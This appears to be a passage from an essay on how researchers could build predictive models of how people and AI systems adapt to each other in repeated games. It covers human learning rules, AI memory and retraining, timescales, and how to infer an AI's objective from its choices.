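In their cursor experiments, Chasnov and colleagues came closest to predicting how a person and a machine would adapt to each other. They could calculate the expected positions in advance because they had written the machine's goal and learning rule, controlled its speed, and given people a clear quantity to reduce. With a commercial AI, researchers would have to measure most of these things.

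To predict which outcome will occur, existing models would need a rule for how people learn that fits the choices of people already tested and also predicts those of new participants. The rule would have to allow for people who give up points to resist an unfair partner. The models would also need to specify whether the AI adapts through the current conversation, stored memory or retraining, and how each of these responds to what users do.

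A predictive model would also have to include the speed of each process, from a change of strategy within a game to the release of a retrained AI model. Researchers would have to record what each side can remember, when that memory is reset, and how each side uses it. A count of past rounds would not be enough, because language models differ in how they respond to a longer history.

The AI's objective is probably the hardest part of the model to identify, because the AI may not pursue the payoffs given in the prompt. Researchers could vary the payoffs, the chance of another round and the instructions separately, and infer the objective from how the AI's choices change. They could then test whether the complete model predicts a new set of games more accurately than a much simpler forecast, such as assuming that each player will repeat their last move.
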